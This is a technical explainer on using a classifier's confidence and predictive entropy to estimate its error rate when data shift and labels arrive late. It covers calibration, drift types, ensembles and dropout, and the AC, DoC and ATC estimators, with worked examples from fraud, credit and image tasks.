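# Uncertainty and entropy as stand-ins for a model's error rate when the data change

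## Why a model's uncertainty might stand in for its error rate

The error rate of a deployed machine-learning model is the share of its predictions that are wrong on the data it currently receives. Measuring it requires labels, the true answers for those inputs, which in many applications come late or never. The model's output, however, is available immediately. Most classifiers return a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities may strongly favor one answer or be nearly even. In uncertainty monitoring, an operator uses them as a substitute for labels, tracking how uncertain the predictions are week by week and treating a rise as a sign that errors have gone up too.

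### Late labels

In card fraud the wait is fairly short. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long compromised cards on a real system stayed in use after the first fraudulent payment. Only 1% were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but the large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Cardholders report some frauds themselves, weeks after the payment. A merchant who learns of a fraud through a chargeback (the bank's reversal of a disputed payment) may wait weeks or months, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018).

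Loan outcomes take longer to learn. Lenders commonly treat a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 90 days overdue, and credit scorecard builders often wait two or three years before classifying a loan as good or bad. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a lag of months or years for clinical predictions.

The labels that do arrive may also be a skewed sample. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an error rate computed on the labelled cases is biased as well as out of date if either the model's decision or the label itself affects which labels arrive. Otherwise, it is only out of date.

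Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, measured how much late labels delay the detection of a drop in performance. They simulated a classifier whose precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) declined over about five weeks, and set an alarm to fire when precision had dropped by more than 0.05. With immediate labels, the alarm first fired about ten days in. With labels a week late, it fired a week later. With labels a month late, it never fired, mostly because the simulation ended before the relevant labels would have arrived.

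US bank regulators still treat real outcomes as a central check on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, describes "outcomes analysis" as comparing a model's outputs with what then happened. The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and it states that the approach depends on what data a bank has. Monitoring a model's uncertainty might serve as a check in the months before outcomes are known.

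### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a probability of 0.98 of being legitimate and 0.02 of being fraudulent. The model's *confidence* is the probability of the answer it chooses, here 0.98. *Predictive entropy* takes in all the probabilities and measures how spread out they are. For $K$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

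The unit of entropy is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. With two possible answers, entropy ranges from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split. The payment above has an entropy of 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits, while probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give 0.53 bits. Entropy rises steeply near certainty, so a fall in confidence from 0.98 to 0.88 nearly quadruples it. Computing confidence or entropy requires no labels.

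How well a model's confidence indicates its error rate depends on *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Its expected error rate is then one minus its average confidence. If it classifies 10,000 payments with an average confidence of 0.97, about 300 of the predictions are wrong, and the operator can work this out without any labels.

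The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*. The analyst sorts labelled predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr| .$$

Take 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 70% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03. (For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, analysts often compare the predicted probability of default with the observed default rate instead.)

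An accurate model can be poorly calibrated, and a model that was well calibrated on last year's data may not be on this year's. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, rating a defaulter above a non-defaulter only about 65% of the time. But their predicted probabilities were now off by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, about the size of the rise in the default rate. Shifting all the predictions by a constant removed most of the gap, but the constant was chosen using the 2016 default rate, which an operator without labels would not have known.

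It isn't clear that borrowers had really become riskier. The public dataset includes only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date, so late labels may have distorted the 2016 sample. Shoeibi and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

### How the data can change

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs $x$ change but the relation between an input and its label $y$, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. Under *concept drift*, that relation changes, whether or not the inputs do. NannyML's *Common Pitfalls in Monitoring Default Prediction Models and How to Fix Them*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, gives an example of each. Covariate shift occurs when a bank launches a low-interest loan and attracts people who never applied before, provided that applicants with a given income and history are as likely to repay as they were before the launch. Concept drift occurs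 when, in a recession, people with the same income and history as those who used to repay start to default.

When class frequencies change, each label becomes more or less common, so $P(y)$ changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Flu becoming more common in winter is an example. Suppose a fever with a cough appears in 60% of patients with flu and 6% of patients without it. If 2% of patients have flu, someone with those symptoms has it with a probability of about 17%. If 20% have flu, the probability is about 71%, but a frozen model (one that nobody retrains) still gives 17%. So a change in class frequencies generally alters both the distribution of inputs and $P(y \mid x)$. It is worth naming separately because the correction can be simple, as in the loan data, if someone knows the new frequencies.

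Authors define these terms differently, which matters when comparing their claims. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use "real drift" only when $P(y \mid x)$ changes and the input distribution does not. Others use it for any change in $P(y \mid x)$. "Label shift" usually means a change in class frequencies, but not always.

Speed is a separate matter from type. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, follow earlier work in calling a shift *gradual* when the distance between the data at one step and the data at the next stays under a bound:

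$$W(P_t, P_{t-1}) \le \Delta_t .$$

Here $P_t$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels at step $t$, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one data set must move to match the other. (Their own method needs a stricter smoothness condition.) An *abrupt* shift arrives in one large step. Tan and colleagues give the example of the start of COVID-19 in March 2020, when stock prices suddenly changed. Almost any change satisfies the inequality if $\Delta_t$ is large enough, so "gradual" only means something when the bound is small. Whether a shift counts as gradual also depends on how often someone checks, since a change that takes a month is spread over thirty small steps if the checks are daily but appears as one large step if they are monthly.

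### From changed data to errors

The hope behind uncertainty monitoring is that when the data change, the model becomes less sure, meaning its probabilities spread out, and that it is wrong more often when it is less sure. If this holds, an operator can infer from a rise in average entropy that the error rate has risen, long before the labels arrive.

In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) claim that model uncertainty can serve as "a proxy for the error rate", and they build a drift detector on it. Their motivating case is a factory that replaces manual inspection at the end of the line with a model reading sensor data. Raw materials vary, machines wear and sensors age, but the factory no longer has a steady supply of fresh inspection results to check the model against. They also give a good reason to monitor uncertainty instead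 of the inputs. If a network has learned to give a feature no weight, that feature can change a great deal without altering any predictions. A test on the inputs would then raise an alarm and trigger expensive, unnecessary labelling, while the entropy would not change.

Baier and colleagues cite two earlier papers that report a correlation between uncertainty and errors. A correlation within one test set means that uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones. Monitoring also requires the average uncertainty over a whole batch to move with the error rate when the data change, and either relationship can hold without the other.

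Labels can change while the inputs stay the same. A frozen model gives the same probabilities for the same inputs, so if the mix of inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of confidence and entropy, even if the error rate does. Lafrance and colleagues simulated such a case using a survey on mental health in the technology workplace. Their classifier predicted who had sought treatment, and relied heavily on whether people reported that their condition interfered with work. The simulation gradually weakened the relation between that answer and treatment to half its strength, and left the inputs unchanged. The error rate rose from about 21% to 30%, but three families of input monitors did not reliably detect the change. The study did not test entropy, but entropy couldn't have detected the change either, because the model's probabilities stayed the same.

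Baier and colleagues admit that their detector can't detect a change in the labels alone, which they call "label shift", and assume that in most real settings labels don't change without some change in the inputs. That seems plausible for a factory, where a worn machine usually leaves traces in the sensor data. The assumption is much less safe for fraud because, as Solozobov points out, attackers adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. Solozobov tested a combination of three label-free monitors, one of them based on uncertainty, on about 590,000 online transactions with artificially added changes. The combination detected the shifts that changed the inputs in every monitoring window but missed the shift that changed only the labels.

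The inputs can also change without lowering the model's confidence. Baier and colleagues warn that a neural network's output probabilities can be unjustifiably high on unusual data, and they expect this to happen when data drift. The result is a *confident error*, a wrong prediction made with high confidence and low entropy. If the model makes many of these errors at once, its average entropy may stay flat or fall while its error rate rises.

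Confidence can also drop without an increase in errors. Suppose the new low-interest loan brings in first-time borrowers with short credit histories. The model used to give its typical applicant a 0.95 probability of repaying, but it gives these borrowers 0.75. It still predicts that all of them will repay, and 95% do. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.81 bits, while the error rate stays at 5%. Solozobov mentions that false alarms like this can lead to unnecessary retraining and make operators stop trusting the monitor.

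A healthy model produces a flat entropy chart, but the chart can also stay flat when only the labels change or when the model makes a run of confident errors. An operator can't distinguish these cases from the chart alone.

### Two meanings of "uncertainty"

The word "uncertainty" is ambiguous. It may refer to how uncertain a single prediction is, which entropy measures, or to how far off the monitor's estimate of the error rate might be.

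Uncertainty about individual predictions can be high when uncertainty about the error rate is low, and vice versa. If a calibrated model makes 10,000 independent predictions, all at 60% confidence, each prediction is quite uncertain, but the estimated error rate of 40% is accurate to within about one percentage point. If a model reports 98% confidence on every prediction just after an abrupt shift, each prediction looks nearly certain and the estimated error rate is 2%. But nobody knows whether the model is still calibrated after the shift, so the true error rate could be 2% or 30%.

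Baier and colleagues and Koebler and colleagues both use "uncertainty" in their papers' titles, but the former mean the model's uncertainty, while the latter mainly mean the uncertainty of their method's estimate. Koebler and colleagues' method links each new input to labelled source data and uses those data to infer the missing label. Where the linked points have contradictory labels, the method marks the estimate as less reliable. From here on, "uncertainty" alone means the model's uncertainty about a prediction, and the other kind is called "uncertainty of the estimate".

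The term "prediction uncertainty" can mislead anyone looking for a method that works without labels. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a "prediction uncertainty index" as one minus the probability that the model gave to the *true* answer. If a model calls a fraudulent payment legitimate with 98% confidence, the index is 0.98, while the entropy is 0.14 bits. The index detects this confident error, which entropy misses, only because it is calculated using the true label.

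## Choosing and computing the uncertainty score

The scores differ mostly in how much computation they need. Top confidence, entropy and margin density use probabilities that the model already returns. Monte Carlo dropout needs several runs of the model for each input, and an ensemble needs several separately trained models. These last two methods usually improve calibration, but they don't always give a better warning.

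### Scores from a single output

The simplest score is one minus the top confidence. Entropy takes no more computation. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on the top confidence, so both scores rank predictions the same way. With three or more answers, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 1.37 bits, though the top confidence is the same.

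To compare scores, researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For detecting errors, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score $u$ than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(u(x_{\text{wrong}}) > u(x_{\text{right}})\bigr).$$

A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. On a ten-class image classifier, *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.923 for both top confidence and entropy, which gave almost identical rankings. A more elaborate score, the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images, reached only 0.822. Adding it to confidence and entropy lowered their combined AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

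Some papers use AUROC for a different task, telling new data from old, and a score can do well at one task and badly at the other. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) describes a model of human movement whose top confidence separated the original recordings from new gym footage with an AUROC of 0.943. But within the gym footage, confidence was high whether the model was right or wrong.

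AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. It could be the same whether a shift lowered every confidence by 0.1 or lowered none, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the batch average follows the error rate.

Average confidence and average entropy can also diverge even when the two scores rank predictions the same way. Suppose a two-answer model makes every prediction at 0.9 confidence one week, and the next week makes half at 1.0 and half at 0.8. Average confidence stays at 0.9, but average entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.36 bits. Average confidence is easier to interpret, because a calibrated model's expected error rate is one minus its average confidence.

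### Margin density

*Margin density* is the share of inputs that fall close to the model's decision boundary, where its answer would switch. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, built a drift detector on it. For a model that gives probabilities to two classes, an input counts if those probabilities differ by no more than a threshold $\theta$:

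$$MD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|p(y{=}1 \mid x_i) - p(y{=}0 \mid x_i)| \le \theta\,\bigr].$$

With Sethi and Kantardzic's usual threshold of 0.5, every prediction with a top confidence of 0.75 or less counts as uncertain. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can, the inputs inside the gap count as uncertain. For models that return no probabilities, such as simple decision trees, Sethi and Kantardzic train many models on random subsets of the features and use their votes to measure uncertainty.

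Because of the cut-off, this score misses some changes in confidence. The drop from 0.98 to 0.88 that nearly quadruples entropy leaves margin density at zero. Sethi and Kantardzic want some of this insensitivity, because changes far from the boundary seldom cause errors. In one of their synthetic tests, moving the data away from the boundary changed the inputs a great deal but not the error rate, and margin density fell by only 0.04. When the data moved the same distance toward the boundary, the error rate rose by 0.05 and margin density by 0.42.

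In two other synthetic cases, margin density fell while the error rate rose. In one, the points landed far from the boundary but on the wrong side of it, so the model made many confident errors. The error rate rose by 0.50 and margin density fell by 0.05. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such a drastic change rare and would leave it to a separate novelty detector. In the other case, the original data had been crowded around the boundary, so margin density fell by 0.72 while the error rate rose by 0.41. Their detector therefore reacts to both rises and falls in margin density.

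On four real streams of spam, phishing and network-intrusion data, the detector used labels only after an alarm, for between 5% and 19% of each stream. With retraining after confirmed alarms, accuracy was on average about one percentage point from that of a detector with every label. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a logistic regression that relied on few features, however, the detector raised no alarm on the phishing stream, and accuracy was the same as with no monitoring. Their explanation is that a change in some features pushes inputs into the margin only if the model spreads its weight over many features.

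### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on during prediction. The operator runs each input through the network several times, gets slightly different probabilities each time, and averages them. A *deep ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights. In both cases, with $M$ sets of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the score is the confidence or entropy of

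$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m .$$

Dropout and ensembles both multiply the computation for each prediction by $M$. Dropout adds almost nothing to training or storage, but an ensemble multiplies those too. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier in 15 minutes, or 18 with dropout, while an ensemble of four took 75 minutes.

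### Splitting the entropy

With several outputs for each input, total entropy splits into the average entropy of the members and a remainder that measures how much they disagree:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\Bigl[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)\Bigr]}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalizing the split. Many authors call the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning noise in the data, and the disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning the model's lack of knowledge.

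If two fraud models each give a payment a 0.5 probability of being fraudulent, the average is also 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, which leaves a disagreement of 0. The payment may be inherently ambiguous, with half of all similar payments fraudulent. If one model instead gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the average and the total entropy stay the same, but each model's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

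Disagreement is the part that should react to unfamiliar inputs, because training pushes all the members toward the same answers where there are data, and nothing makes them agree elsewhere. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, trained an ensemble on one set of photographs and found that average disagreement was 3.2 times as high on photographs from another set.

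But ensemble members can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, note that when every member is confidently wrong, both parts of the entropy are low. Disagreement among $M$ members also can't exceed $\log_2 M$ bits (1 bit for two members, 2.3 for five), so once it reaches that limit, a larger shift can't raise it. Aldomà and colleagues tested five networks, trained to recognize animals and vehicles, on a mixture of images that included photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but the networks didn't disagree systematically more on them than on the familiar images.

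Zamyatin and colleagues used the same two image collections and found average disagreement about seven times as high on the house numbers. The results may be compatible, since Aldomà and colleagues arranged the images by entropy, and familiar and unfamiliar images with the same entropy could well have similar disagreement. That is a serious problem for detecting individual unfamiliar inputs, but less so for monitoring a batch average.

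Other work suggests that even average disagreement can fail to track the error rate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process graph data, such as linked records. Separately trained members converged to nearly the same predictions and kept agreeing under covariate shift while their errors grew. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a theoretical reason by proving that disagreement in ordinary ensembles depends on the members' initial weights and training, not on what the data leave unknown. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), disagreement can also shrink as the members get larger, because a large model already behaves somewhat like an ensemble.

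Splitting total entropy into disagreement and average entropy may not help an operator much, even when the split works. On heavily corrupted images, the error rate of Zamyatin and colleagues' ensemble rose from 5% to 43%. Disagreement rose to 4.8 times its earlier level and average entropy to about 4.2 times, so an operator watching only total entropy would have missed little.

### Tests under shift

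Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the best-known comparison of these methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which is now mainly of historical interest. They corrupted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicted clicks on online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing some of its categorical inputs with random values. One of the methods they compared was *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, set using labelled source data, before converting them to probabilities.

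Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift became more intense. The table gives the upper quartile of the expected calibration error, the value that a quarter of the shifted test sets exceeded.

| Data | Single model | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet (larger images) | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
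| Advertisement clicks | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

Ensembles did best on images, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit. On the advertisement data, which are closer to what a bank or an insurer would have, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single model.

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated part of the image test in 2026 and got similar results. Uncertainty rose on heavily corrupted images, but by much too little to match the error rate. On these images, their single model had an error rate of 44% and a calibration error of 0.32. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average confidence was about 0.88, which implies an error rate of 12%. The same calculation for the ensemble gives 22%, but its actual error rate was 43%.

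*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration error fell as corruption increased. The error fell because accuracy dropped faster than confidence, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand could therefore increase calibration error under corruption. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's by 0.034 under the strongest corruption.

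*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar limit for models of satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, temperature scaling left the calibration error at 0.40.

Ensembles look somewhat better under real shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts such as changes of scanner, hospital or location. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of three improved calibration for both kinds. Calibrating each member before averaging worked best. For a single model, they recommend adding a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data.

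Monte Carlo dropout has performed less well. When Turkoglu and colleagues applied it to BERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment task, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9%. It also lowered accuracy on all four of their image tasks. With a larger language model, LLaMA-2-7B, it made little difference.

For ranking errors, the extra computation that elaborate scores require is generally hard to justify. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes that these scores rarely beat those from a single output. It cites a benchmark on medical images under shift in which no score was best across all settings. The paper also uses single-output scores as the baseline for perturbation consistency, which measures whether an answer stays the same after small changes to the input.

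### Five signals on financial text

The ranking of uncertainty scores can change with the data, as Zheng, Li and colleagues show in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (August 2026). They trained models to find the names of people, organizations and places in text, using about 1,000 sentences from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then tested the models on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general-interest tweets.

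One model was an encoder, a version of BERT that assigns a label to each word. The other was a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which wrote out the names and their types in a structured format called JSON. Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, each with a probability, and Zheng and colleagues computed five confidence signals for this model:

- *Sequence probability* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the output.
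- *Token probability* is their ordinary mean.
- *Span probability* is the geometric mean over only the tokens that make up the name.
- *Type probability* is the same for the tokens of the type label, such as "organization".
- *Self-consistency* is the share of five randomly sampled outputs that contain the same name with the same type.

The table gives each signal's AUROC for telling right extractions from wrong ones, and the range of its calibration error over the three test sets.

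| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Token probability | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Span probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Type probability | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Self-consistency | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Encoder's confidence | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.07–0.10 |

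Sequence probability was the language model's best signal on filings, but span probability was better on news and tweets. The difference on tweets was well outside sampling error. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the brackets, quotation marks and field names that make up most of the output. The model produces these tokens with near certainty whatever the input, so they dilute any doubt about the name. On tweets, average sequence probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong predictions, though only about 31% of the extracted names were right.

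Self-consistency was much better calibrated but took about six times as much computation. On news and tweets, however, it was poorly calibrated for the predictions with the highest agreement. The model tended to label prominent capitalized words as names in all five samples, so their agreement reflected a stable bias.

The encoder's AUROC fell furthest, from 0.922 to 0.633 and 0.615, but its calibration error stayed low. Average confidence can't differ from the share of correct predictions by more than the expected calibration error. On news, the encoder's average confidence was therefore within about seven percentage points of 39%, the share of its extracted names that were correct. On filings, 67% were correct. An operator watching the encoder's average confidence would have seen it drop, even though confidence had become a poor guide to which names were wrong. But the average wouldn't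 have shown that the encoder missed about 82% of the names in tweets, because a name it doesn't extract has no confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues also tested having the language model answer only where span probability is high. On filings, 34% of all sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% of the most confident 40% did. On news, the error rate fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only for a small share of sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and the researchers could not use any signal to identify a usefully large group of reliable ones. They recommend checking for a severe shift first, using confidence only within familiar kinds of text, and sending the rest to people.

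The models were small and the tweets weren't about finance, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The best signal under shift also depended on the model. In a single run with a model three times as large, self-consistency became the best signal on both news and tweets.

### What to log and compare

An operator should log the full set of probabilities for each prediction, along with the time, the model version and an identifier for matching the label when it arrives. The operator can later compute top confidence, entropy and margin density from the probabilities, but can't recover the probabilities from a stored average. Measuring disagreement in an ensemble requires each member's probabilities. For a language model, the log should hold each token and its log-probability (plus token entropy, if the software returns it), so that the operator can separate the answer from the formatting around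 it.

Before choosing a score, the operator can test the candidates on past data by freezing a model trained on the oldest labelled data, running it on later data in monthly batches, and computing the error rate, the average of each score and the AUROC for every batch. If the past data contain no large change, the operator can simulate one by leaving a region, product or customer group out of training. A random split is unsuitable because it tests every score on familiar data. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a random split would have favored sequence probability, which ranked fourth of the five signals on news and third on tweets.

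The most important property of a monitoring score is how closely its batch average follows the error rate, especially in the worst batches and in those where the inputs changed but the error rate didn't. AUROC matters more if the operator also wants to send individual doubtful cases to a person. Top confidence is a sensible default. The choice of score has hardly mattered in tests of drift detection, so an ensemble is worth the extra compute only if it clearly beats a single model on the shifted batches.

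## Turning the score into an error estimate, and what that assumes

To convert an average confidence of 0.88 or an average entropy of 0.35 bits into an error rate, an operator has to assume something about how confidence and errors are related on the target data. Three simple methods are average confidence, difference of confidences, and average thresholded confidence, and each relies on a different assumption. They can give very different estimates for the same predictions, and without target labels an operator can't tell which assumption holds.

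### Three estimates from the same predictions

Suppose a loan model has made ten predictions on labelled source data that it wasn't trained on. Its confidences were

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60,

and two of the ten predictions were wrong. It has since made ten predictions on target data, with no labels yet, at confidences of

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55.

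Ten is far too few in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

*Average confidence* (AC) takes one minus the mean confidence on the target data, $\bar c_T$, as the error rate:

$$\hat e_{\text{AC}} = 1 - \bar c_T = 1 - 0.802 = 19.8\%.$$

The estimate doesn't use the source data. On the source data, the same calculation gives an error rate of 13.3%, but 20% of the predictions were wrong, so this model was already overconfident by 6.7 percentage points before the data changed.

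*Difference of confidences* (DoC) starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence. In terms of errors, it adds the fall to the source error rate $e_S$:

$$\hat e_{\text{DoC}} = e_S + (\bar c_S - \bar c_T) = 0.20 + (0.867 - 0.802) = 26.5\%.$$

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in a longer form in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They artificially altered labelled data, measured how much confidence and accuracy dropped each time, and fitted a regression to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. The plain subtraction, which they call "DoC-Feat", needs no altered data.

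*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) counts predictions instead of averaging them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of source predictions below it equals the source error rate. The estimate is the share of target predictions below the same threshold:

$$P_S(c < t) = e_S, \qquad \hat e_{\text{ATC}} = P_T(c < t).$$

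In the example, the threshold has to leave two source predictions below it, those at 0.70 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 does this. Five of the ten target confidences are below 0.75, so the estimated error rate is 50%. But any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.80 fits the source data equally well, and the estimate depends on which one the operator picks. A threshold of 0.71 gives 30%, and 0.73 gives 40%. With thousands of source predictions, the range of possible thresholds is usually very narrow.

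ATC also works with entropy instead of confidence, counting the predictions whose entropy is above a threshold. For a model with two possible answers, the result is the same because both scores rank predictions the same way.

(Anyone implementing the first two methods from Garg and colleagues' paper should check the signs. The printed formulas mix up accuracy and error, and the one for DoC gives a lower error rate when confidence falls.)

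### What each method holds fixed

The *confidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. AC assumes the gap on the target data is zero, while DoC assumes it is the same as on the source data, which is 6.7 points in the example. If the model is calibrated on the source data, the gap there is zero and the two methods give the same estimate.

With a source gap $g_S$ and a target gap $g_T$, AC is off by $g_T$ and DoC by $g_T - g_S$, so DoC is closer whenever the gaps have the same sign and the target gap is more than half the source gap. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) say in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that DoC helps only if the gap grows, which is too strict. If the gap shrinks from 6.7 points to 5, for example, AC is off by 5 points and DoC by 1.7. If the gap disappears, AC is exact and DoC is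 off by 6.7 points.

ATC doesn't assume that every prediction below the threshold is wrong. Some of them will be right, and some above the threshold will be wrong, but the estimate is exact as long as these two groups are the same size:

$$P(c<t) - P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{right},\, c<t) - P(\text{wrong},\, c \ge t).$$

Choosing $t$ on the source data makes the right-hand side zero there. ATC assumes that it stays zero on the target data.

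Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, treat DoC, ATC and temperature scaling as versions of one procedure. In each, the operator adjusts a parameter (an offset, a threshold or a temperature) until the estimate matches the known accuracy on the source data, then applies it unchanged to the target data.

ATC reacts to a fall in confidence much more strongly than AC and DoC. If the confidence of a prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the AC and DoC estimates rise by 0.06 of an error, while the ATC estimate, with a threshold of 0.75, rises by a whole error. This helps if the model's confidence tends to fall too little when its accuracy drops, but it exaggerates the change in error rate if the model stays calibrated.

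Suppose a calibrated model with several possible answers makes 90% of its source predictions at 0.95 confidence and 10% at 0.45. Its error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 10%, so ATC's threshold falls between the two confidence levels. On the target data, the model is still calibrated but makes 30% of its predictions at 0.45 and the rest at 0.95. The true error rate is 20%. AC and DoC both estimate 20%, while ATC estimates 30%.

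### When average confidence is right

Researchers used AC for years as a simple baseline to beat, without analyzing it in any detail. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, meaning that it is right on average over many batches, provided that the model is calibrated on the target data. The proof is short. Let $S$ be the confidence of a random target prediction, and let $C$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

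$$E[S] = \int s\, p_T(s)\, ds = \int P_T(C{=}1 \mid S{=}s)\, p_T(s)\, ds = P_T(C{=}1).$$

The first expression is the expected confidence and the last is the accuracy. The middle step replaces $s$ with the probability of being right at confidence $s$, which is exactly what calibration means. Every probability here refers to the target data, so calibration on the source data isn't enough. (For the average to come out right, a weaker condition would do, since overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another.)

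Kivimäki and colleagues also show that the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges on the true accuracy as the batch grows. For $n$ independent predictions, the mean confidence has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, so its standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points for a batch of 100 and about 2.2 for a batch of 500.

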